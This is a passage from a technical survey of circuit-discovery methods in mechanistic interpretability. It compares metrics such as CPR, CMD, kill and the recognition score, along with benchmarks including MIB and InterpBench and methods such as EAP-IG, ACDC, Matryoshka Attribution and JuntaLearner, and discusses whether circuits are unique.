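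A circuit can score high on faithfulness and low on kill, or the reverse. For max(a, b), the circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0, because b still produces the output after a is removed. For min(a, b), the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and a kill of 1. A low kill score can therefore reveal that a circuit leaves out backups, but it can also understate the role of heads that have backups, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small.

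A circuit could get a high kill score by including components that the model needs for everything. To detect this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patch the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and calculate

net(C) = min(1, kill on the target task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose patching an IOI circuit gives a kill of 0.8 on IOI and of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on three other tasks. The negative value counts as 0, so improving one task cannot offset damage to another. The average damage is 0.4 / 3 = 0.13, and net is 0.8 − 0.13 = 0.67. The cap at 1 means a circuit doesn't score higher if removing it does more harm than patching every head, as happened to Shi and colleagues with whole models.

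The net score depends heavily on which other tasks the researcher picks. One of the tasks in the paper is continuing repeated sequences, and the hand-found IOI circuit contains induction heads, which do that. A correct IOI circuit could therefore score lower because it includes heads that both tasks use. A low net score shows that the circuit is not specific to its task, but the real mechanism may not be specific to the task either.

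#### Giving small circuits more weight

The remaining measure, the circuit recognition score, is a different way to summarise a curve. CPR and CMD give the step from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%. Circuits below 1% take up less than a hundredth of the axis, though these are the ones most researchers want. The recognition score is instead

CRS = Σ wj × min(1, h(sizej)) / Σ wj

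where h is the curve and each weight wj is the gap between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts about as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the formula to faithfulness at MIB's ten sizes, and to kill and net for circuits of 1 to about 25 heads.

They show how much this matters with two faithfulness curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In one, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest size onward. In the other, faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the candidate components, and then overshoots.

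| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, although the difference in CMD is tiny. Its failure below 1% barely affects its scores on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, that failure covers about a third of the range, and the recognition score reverses the order.

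The recognition score treats every value above 1 as 1, so it would give the same result for the two invented curves in the CPR example, even though one overshoots by 40%. A reader who cares about matching the model still needs CMD. Kill also measures nearly the same quantity that JuntaLearner's usual training objective maximises, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge, so a high kill score is less surprising for JuntaLearner, their own method, than it would be for another.

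### Models with a known circuit

None of these metrics can show that a circuit is the right one. To check that, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know, such as a transformer that Tracr has compiled from a program. Even in these models, the choice of ablation affects which components count as part of the correct circuit.

In the Tracr model that calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x", an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in the original and counterfactual prompts, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues searched with counterfactual ablation but scored the results against the reference circuit for zero ablation. Miller and colleagues corrected the reference and adapted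 Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, so the low scores in the 2023 evaluation were partly due to how the results were scored.

Perfect scores for three methods also suggest that the Tracr circuits are too easy. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, it has no superposition, and the program uses only a small part of each activation.

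InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a known circuit. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training combines three goals:

1. The network must give the right output on ordinary inputs.
2. Each step of the program has an assigned component in the network. Researchers run two inputs and copy the component's activation from one run to the other, then do the same with the matching step of the program. The network's output must change as the program's does.
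3. Copying the activation of any unassigned component must leave the output unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues added the third goal to interchange intervention training. Without it, an unassigned component can perform part of the computation while the assigned ones still respond correctly, so the "known" circuit would be wrong. In their tests, components outside the circuit had much weaker effects in networks trained with this goal than in networks trained without it.

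Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the InterpBench models resemble conventional ones. They trained conventional transformers on 11 of the tasks, ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at different thresholds, and measured accuracy. The results for the conventional models correlated more closely with those for InterpBench models than with those for Tracr models. On the 16 main models, the benchmark also showed a difference between ACDC and the node version of Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which the 2023 tests had not shown clearly.

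These models are still simple. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and each network performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. An unassigned component may also add a constant to the output, because copying its activation between inputs would then leave the output unchanged. Zero ablation would remove that constant, so the official circuit is correct only for some ablations, as in the Tracr example. The training also forces each network into a program-like structure, which ordinary language model training does not do.

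MIB's tests include an InterpBench-style IOI model whose circuit edges are known, so Mueller and colleagues can report the area under the ROC curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. For an ordinary model, the best and worst possible values of CPR and CMD are unknown.

### When the score picks the worse circuit

A search method is limited by the score it optimizes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. It used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary trained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion.

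Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out agreement was the share of 100 different prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave the same answer. For both scores, values from other prompts replaced the parts of the model left out of the circuit. On Greater-Than, the second score counted correct years instead of agreement. Misranking here means that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has the lower agreement.

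Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand to rule out any effect of the search. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of a known circuit with components outside it. When faithfulness also used values from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the four ordinary tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. With zero ablation, the rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%.

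They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows misranking rates among circuits from the same method on the four ordinary tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss in held-out agreement, in percentage points, when faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
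|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the metric made little difference. With values from other prompts, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of these pairs overall, logit difference 16.4%, and probability difference 17.6%.

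Many of the reversals involve small differences. With 100 held-out prompts, one percentage point is about one prompt, and nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than were almost perfect. A metric that compares whole probability distributions will also sometimes rank circuits differently from one based only on the chosen answer. But this doesn't explain the larger failures. Among the edited circuits for ordinary tasks, 333 of 2,879 misrankings involved a difference of at least five percentage points when the replacement values came from other prompts, as did 10,607 of 16,234 when the replacement values were zeros.

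This test cannot fully support the claim in the paper's title, because held-out agreement also measures behaviour under ablation. Geng and colleagues are therefore comparing two measures of the same kind, and a circuit could do well on both and still differ from the mechanism. The InterpBench tasks come closest to a test of mechanism, because their reference circuits are known to be right. On one of these tasks, an edited circuit scored higher than the true one on faithfulness under zero ablation in 71.7% of comparisons, even though the agreement of those edited circuits with the model was on average 61 points lower. When the ablation used values from other prompts instead of zeros, the rate on the same task was 1.1%.

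Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation changes that input, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacement values. To test this, they picked 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the model's original signals on some connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of connections that, once restored, made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, on held-out prompts as well.

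The search made up to 50 attempts per pair, some of which restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections, and therefore much of the original model. The 96% would also be more informative next to the rate at which the same procedure overturns correct rankings. Stronger evidence comes from the 60 pairs in which restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the 17 or so connections into a single component. Geng and colleagues suggest that circuit discovery should include a search for such inputs and a test of whether the components that supply them belong in the circuit.

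## Results of testing the methods side by side

Most head-to-head results for circuit discovery come from MIB, because it tests every method on the same models and prompts, with the same metrics. EAP-IG did best in MIB's first round of tests, but newer methods have since overtaken it on one metric. The methods rank differently in other tests.

### How MIB runs the comparison

Mueller and colleagues test the methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Two of their four tasks, IOI and arithmetic, were already popular with interpretability researchers. The arithmetic prompts ask for the sum or difference of two numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two tasks because few people had studied them, which makes it harder for a method to do well just because it suits familiar tasks. One is a simple multiple-choice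 test (MCQA) in which the prompt states the colour of an object and the model picks the letter of the matching answer. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which consists of school science questions and has an Easy and a Challenge version.

The benchmark doesn't test a model on tasks it does badly, so GPT-2 small is tested only on IOI and Llama on every task. It also leaves out arithmetic for Qwen and Gemma because they split numbers into single digits. This leaves twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately.

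Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. In IOI, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject, so "Nick and John … Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Nick and John … Bob offered a nail to". The changed prompt gives no good basis for predicting one of the first two names over the other. The arithmetic counterfactuals use different numbers, and the multiple-choice ones change the order of the answers or the symbols that label them.

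Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set, and can check their results on a public test set. For the leaderboard, they upload either a score for every component or nine circuits that contain 0.1% to 50% of the edges. MIB evaluates the uploads on a private test set. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not appear in the public ones. The MCQA test sets have only 50 prompts each, so small differences on that task mean little.

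Mueller and colleagues dropped any method that needed more than a week to run. They could run exact edge patching and EAP with optimal ablation only on GPT-2 small and Qwen. They also ran Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) only on those two models, because it ran out of memory on larger ones, even on an 80-gigabyte graphics card with one prompt at a time.

### MIB's first results

The table shows CMD (lower is better) followed by CPR (higher is better) on the public test set for five of the twelve pairs. One EAP-IG row is for the version that mixes the two prompts' input embeddings, and the other is for the version that mixes each node's outputs on the two prompts.

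| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen | MCQA, Llama | ARC Easy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
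| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.32 / 1.69 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
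| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | – | – |

A CPR of about 0.25 means that a method has done no better than a random circuit. Arora and colleagues explain that a random circuit usually recovers almost none of the model's performance with half of the model's edges and all of it with 100%, and the area under a straight line between those two points is 0.25. The corresponding CMD is 0.75.

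Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG on inputs performs best on average on both metrics. Its advantage over plain EAP is clearest when the sign of the scores matters. MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. On IOI in Qwen, EAP has a respectable CMD of 0.15, but its CPR of 0.26 is slightly worse than random, while EAP-IG's is 1.63. EAP therefore found edges that matter to Qwen but did not reliably identify which ones help.

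On Llama's multiple-choice tasks, the most realistic in the benchmark, plain EAP did at least as well as both versions of EAP-IG when measured by CMD, where lower is better. On ARC Challenge, for example, EAP scored 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the inputs version of EAP-IG and 0.37 for the activations version. So averaging gradients does not always help.

#### Why exact patching can lose

Exact edge patching measures the effect that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. It had the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, but on the same task in Qwen its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG on inputs.

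Exact patching did not beat EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they ran exact patching on fewer examples to save time. Another possible explanation is that exact patching measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together, as a circuit does. More computing power could fix only the first problem. UGS evaluates many edges at once but did not beat EAP-IG either, so the benchmark doesn't settle which explanation matters more.

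UGS has CPR scores close to 1 on IOI because it is trained to find circuits that match the full model. A low CPR is therefore not a failure for UGS, but its CMD of 0.20 on MCQA in Qwen is a weakness.

#### Nodes, information flow and the choice of ablation

Node-level methods usually score badly in MIB because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each dimension of a node's output separately, but the circuits still could not be as sparse as edge-level ones. The exceptions are on CPR, where node attribution patching with integrated gradients had the highest scores on MCQA in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87). Its CMD on Llama was poor, however, at 0.33, more than twice EAP-IG's.

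Information flow routes, which compares vectors instead of intervening on them, usually did better than random but far worse than the gradient methods. On IOI in Llama, it did worse than random by both metrics, with a CMD of 0.83 and a CPR of 0.09.

The benchmark also tested EAP with mean and optimal ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 small, these gave CMDs of 0.29 and 0.30, compared with 0.03 for counterfactual ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation. The result therefore shows the value of using the same ablation to find and test a circuit, but not that counterfactual ablation is better in general.

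#### The model with a known circuit

The methods rank differently on the InterpBench-style model, where Mueller and colleagues can score them by how well they recover the known edges. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
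| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

On the small artificial model, EAP-IG on inputs only ties with information flow routes, although it performs best overall on the four ordinary models. Mean ablation does better than counterfactual ablation on the artificial model, and exact patching does worse than guessing. Results from one small artificial model can't overturn those from the other four. But it is the only part of the circuit track with a known correct answer, and its results don't confirm the ranking by faithfulness.

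### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, and most entries covered only the three required pairs in the table below. The scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, and CMD is again listed before CPR.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
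| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Isolating Path Effects | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

The organisers describe all of these as private-test scores, but the baseline row exactly matches MIB's public-test results, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in CMD are not worth interpreting. The organisers also list the 0.54 in the last row under arithmetic on Llama, presumably by mistake, since the team tested only GPT-2 and Qwen.

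On IOI in GPT-2 small, the baseline's CMD was already 0.03, so there was almost no room to match the model more closely. A perfect match at every circuit size would give a CPR of 1, so the rise from 1.85 to 2.43 means that the new circuits favour the right name even more strongly than the full model does. This rise shows progress in finding helpful components, but not in reproducing the model.

#### Ensembles

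In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods, hoping that their errors would differ. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the minimum score, which keeps edges that every method rates highly, or the maximum, which keeps edges that any method rates highly.

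The sequential ensemble runs EAP-IG first, then refines the result with Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues. Mondorf and colleagues rank the edges in each layer by absolute EAP-IG score and turn the ranks into starting values for the mask, so high-ranked edges begin with a high chance of staying. They then train the mask for 1,000 steps. Because a mask value indicates how strongly to keep an edge but not whether the edge helps or hurts, they restore the sign from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient of the metric with respect to the mask.

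The hybrid ensemble, which averages all four sets of scores, raised the average CPR on the private test set from 1.59 to 1.83. The parallel ensemble's average stayed at 1.59 because a drop on MCQA from 1.15 to 0.79 cancelled its gains on IOI. Plain EAP and EAP-IG on activations both have low CPRs on MCQA, so including them probably lowered the average.

None of the ensembles clearly improved the average CMD. Mondorf and colleagues report 0.03 for both the hybrid and the baseline. However, their baseline figures for the inputs version match the private-test scores that Mueller and colleagues give for the activations version. With Mueller and colleagues' figures for the inputs version, the hybrid would look better on MCQA, at 0.04 against the baseline's 0.08. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they could not exactly reproduce the public baselines.

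#### Choosing edges more carefully

Most new methods change how researchers score edges. In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the method for building a circuit from them.

They first noticed that some scores change sign with the sample of prompts. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% on MCQA in Qwen. To remove such edges, they draw ten resamples of the training data, score every edge on each, and compute an interval around the average:

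average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √10)

The test keeps an edge only if the whole interval around its average score lies on one side of a threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval extends 0.031 either way, so at a threshold of zero the test would remove an edge with an average score of 0.02 and keep one with 0.04. The spread across resamples already estimates the uncertainty of the average score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow and the test more lenient than it looks.

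Nikankin and colleagues also control the share of a circuit's edges with positive scores, which help the model give the right answer. Suppose five edges score 5, −4, −3, 2 and 1, and the circuit can include three. Choosing by absolute value gives 5, −4 and −3, so two of the three edges work against the right answer. With a positive-edge ratio of two-thirds, the method first selects the two edges with the highest positive scores, 5 and 2, and then the remaining edge with the largest absolute score, −4.

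Their other change replaces the greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best edge that feeds the circuit. A greedy search can miss a valuable edge that lies behind a weak one:

| Route | Score of edge into the node | Score of edge from the node to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Through B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the circuit is limited to two edges, the greedy search chooses B because 3 is more than 1, then completes that route for a total of 5. Integer linear programming instead looks for the whole circuit with the highest total score, within the edge limit and with the requirement that every node between the input and the output have an edge in and an edge out. Here it would choose the route through A.

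The gains on the public test set were small. The positive-edge ratio with integer programming slightly improved CMD on four of six model-task pairs, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On IOI in Gemma, CMD got worse, from 0.066 to 0.076. Bootstrapping with integer programming improved CPR on four of the six pairs, with the largest gain on IOI in Qwen, from 2.27 to 2.51. CPR got worse on the other two pairs, both in Gemma.

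Bootstrapping worked well for only one of the two metrics. On the validation sets, it raised CPR on all six pairs when used alone, but it worsened CMD on IOI in Qwen from 0.025 to 0.285. In the organisers' results, the selection method also did much worse than the baseline on MCQA in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. Nikankin and colleagues did not cover that pair in their own paper.

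In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but those circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the EAP-IG scores are the weak point. If the scores are wrong, choosing the set of edges with the highest total doesn't help much.

Their greedy baseline on IOI in GPT-2 small had a CPR of 2.49, while Mueller and colleagues reported 1.85 for the same scoring method. This difference is far larger than the new techniques' improvement over the baseline. The difference may come from the selection step, since Mueller and colleagues usually just took the top-scoring edges.

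#### Paths

Brunello and colleagues entered Isolating Path Effects, which scores whole paths from input to output. The method was among the best on GPT-2 small. As they expected, replacing a path's effect with its counterfactual value worked better there than deleting it. On Qwen, the two variants performed about equally, and the scores were much worse. The method's CMD on IOI was 0.57, closer to the 0.72 of random edges than to the 0.02 of EAP-IG. Qwen's extra layers give the search more chances to drop an important path early.

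### Entries from 2026

#### Matryoshka Attribution and RelP

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution, which trains one ranking for circuits of every size, was first on the official leaderboard. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% across model-task pairs.

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' preference for the right answer, measured relative to the empty circuit, was on average 5.6 times the full model's. The same circuits would average at least 4.6 on MIB's CMD metric. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that extreme values at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others.

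Arora and colleagues added a metric called compactness, which measures how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one. This share cannot exceed 100% and is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for more. Matryoshka Attribution still did well on compactness but no longer always scored highest, and integrated gradients was slightly ahead for some choices of unit. Training Matryoshka Attribution more often on small circuits put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat.

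The researchers compared Matryoshka Attribution with baselines they had tuned themselves. These included Edge Pruning's method applied to nodes, as well as GIM and AttnLRP, which, like RelP, change the rules for the backward pass. AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to attention. Matryoshka Attribution beat every baseline on CPR by a statistically significant margin. The weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka Attribution mainly in how they ranked MLP blocks, not attention heads, while AttnLRP produced similar rankings to it.

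That pattern fits the evidence for RelP, whose largest improvement over attribution patching was in estimating the effects of MLP outputs. But the main RelP results measure agreement with exact patching scores, and exact patching did badly on Qwen in MIB.

#### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner, which learns from the effects of removing sets of components, with seven other ways of ranking attention heads. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, subject–verb agreement, addition, repeated sequences and entity tracking (remembering which object is in which box). The table gives each method's average recognition score over the fifteen model–task pairs, with its worst score in brackets. Recognition scores favour small circuits. "Signed" rankings put helpful heads first, and "absolute" rankings ignore whether a head helps or hurts.

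| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.28) |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.40 (0.13) |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.36 (−0.03) |
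| EAP, signed | 0.53 (0.28) | 0.56 (0.31) | 0.45 (0.22) |
| EAP, absolute | 0.43 (0.15) | 0.39 (−0.07) | 0.31 (−0.11) |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.29 (−0.10) |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 (0.24) | 0.44 (0.13) | 0.20 (−0.11) |

The top row overstates how well JuntaLearner compares with the other methods, because it reports the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each pair and metric, and the other methods' results were not selected this way. The default row is a fairer comparison, and its results are almost level with those of exact patching. Using signed scores made a bigger difference than switching from exact patching to JuntaLearner. For example, signed scores raised EAP's kill score from 0.39 to 0.56.

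Matryoshka Attribution had the best worst-case faithfulness and beat the JuntaLearner default on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen pairs. The default did better on the kill measure in twelve pairs and on the net measure in thirteen. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute these differences to training, since each method does best on the measure closest to its training objective.

They also ran both methods on MIB's twelve pairs, using Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits and a single untuned run of JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve pairs was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, so their average CMDs were 0.24 and 0.92. Random edges score about 0.7, so by this measure the circuits from Matryoshka Attribution, the leaderboard's top method, resemble the full model less than random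 ones do. The comparison with random edges is rough because these circuits consist of whole nodes. Judging Matryoshka Attribution by CMD is also a little unfair, because Arora and colleagues trained its ranking to maximise the logit difference, and their method would accept a different objective. Even so, the leaderboard's CPR ranking is a poor guide for anyone who wants a circuit that behaves like the model.

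### When the rankings reverse

EAP-IG on inputs beat EAP overall in MIB, but EAP did better than EAP-IG in the JuntaLearner comparison when both used signed scores. The tests differ in several ways, including the models and the extra weight on small circuits. The results may also differ because Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked only attention heads. If better gradients mainly correct the scores of MLP blocks, as the disagreements found by Arora and colleagues suggest, a test without MLP blocks would miss most of the benefit.

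Syed and colleagues found in 2023 that EAP recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. In a 2026 comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, ACDC did better than EAP's successor, EAP-IG. The task was literal sequence copying, in which the model has to repeat part of its prompt exactly. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%.

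The two comparisons measured different things. Syed and colleagues measured how well each method's edges matched a published circuit, averaged over all thresholds. A method can do well on that test even if no single circuit it produces works. The Pythia comparison ran each circuit at one size and counted correct answers. A circuit for copying depends on a chain of components, so leaving out one essential edge can make it fail, however good the rest of the ranking is. Hanna and colleagues found this on subject–verb agreement, where EAP scored one early edge too low and its small circuits failed completely.

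ACDC is less likely to make this mistake because it runs the remaining circuit after every trial removal, so cutting an edge that has become essential causes a large change in its output. EAP-IG scores edges while the model is intact, or nearly so, and never tests the finished circuit. Comparing the methods at ACDC's circuit size also favours ACDC, because its search stopped at that size. EAP-IG might have recovered much of the accuracy with a somewhat larger circuit.

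A method that failed only on very small circuits could still score well on MIB. Suppose its circuits do nothing with up to 1% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 2% onwards. Its CMD would be about 0.015, as good as almost any result in the benchmark. Yet ACDC's best-known circuit contains only 0.2% of GPT-2 small's edges, which is well within the range where this method fails. MIB also provides no comparison with ACDC, because Mueller and colleagues did not include it among their baselines and no team entered it in the shared task. The evidence for preferring EAP-IG to ACDC therefore mostly concerns speed and larger circuits.

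### Runtime, memory and software

MIB does not score speed, and the organisers of the shared task say they did not compare running times. The missing entries in the tables give some indication of which methods are slow. Exact edge patching soon becomes impractical as models grow. EAP-IG on activations processes each layer separately, so it needs about 160 passes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, while EAP-IG on inputs needs 5. The activations version scored no better on most of Llama's tasks.

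Mask learning over edges can run out of memory before it runs out of time, as happened with UGS. Integer programming adds a separate computation after scoring. Nikankin and colleagues found that it scaled poorly with the number of edges, so they tested only some of MIB's pairs. JuntaLearner is faster than exact patching only on models with many heads.

Researchers can reuse existing code for most of these methods. Mueller and colleagues have published MIB's data and evaluation code, and both the ensemble and edge-selection teams built on it. AutoCircuit, the library by Miller and colleagues, offers efficient versions of several discovery algorithms and many kinds of ablation, so it suits researchers checking whether a result holds when the test changes. CircuitKIT suits those running many algorithms through one workflow. Results from different libraries are not always interchangeable, since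 the name EAP-IG can refer to different calculations.

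## Whether a method finds one circuit or one of many

Researchers usually write about "the IOI circuit", as if each behaviour had exactly one circuit. Benchmark scores do not test this assumption, because they measure how well a method's circuits work, not whether a second search would find the same ones. If several circuits fit a behaviour equally well, the one a researcher publishes may depend as much on the prompts and settings as on the model.

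### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can test every subgraph of a tiny network, but a language model has too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

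Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations, so an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. In the XOR example, 85 circuits meet them, so the explanation is not identifiable.

Each circuit also had many interpretations. To read a neuron as a logic gate, the researchers looked for ways to split its activations into low values (0) and high values (1). As an invented example, suppose a neuron's activations are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

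| Where to split | Inputs that count as high | Resulting gate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | 01, 10, 11 | OR |
| Between 0.5 and 0.6 | 10, 11 | Copy of the first input |
| Between 0.6 and 0.9 | 11 | AND |

All three readings fit, and each allows further options in the next layer. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

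Starting from an algorithm also produced many answers instead of one. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each candidate placement by swapping activations between inputs, as MIB does for single concepts. 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

In networks trained on simple logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to expect fewer alternative explanations in language models, which have to fit many tasks into the same weights.

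The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree, because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection are counted separately. Preferring smaller circuits would remove many of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

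### Two IOI circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that most work on circuit discovery assumes that a single mechanism, or nearly a single one, implements each function. They name this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Against it, they present two subgraphs of a language model that both perform IOI with perfect accuracy and meet the usual quality criteria, but have an overlap of only 4.1%. (The subgraphs are "sheaves", which select individual weights as well as edges.)

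Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of parts the two subgraphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each would overlap by 4.1% if they shared 79 edges. Two random selections, each containing 8% of a model's parts, would overlap about as much, so the two sheaves may be no more alike than expected by chance.

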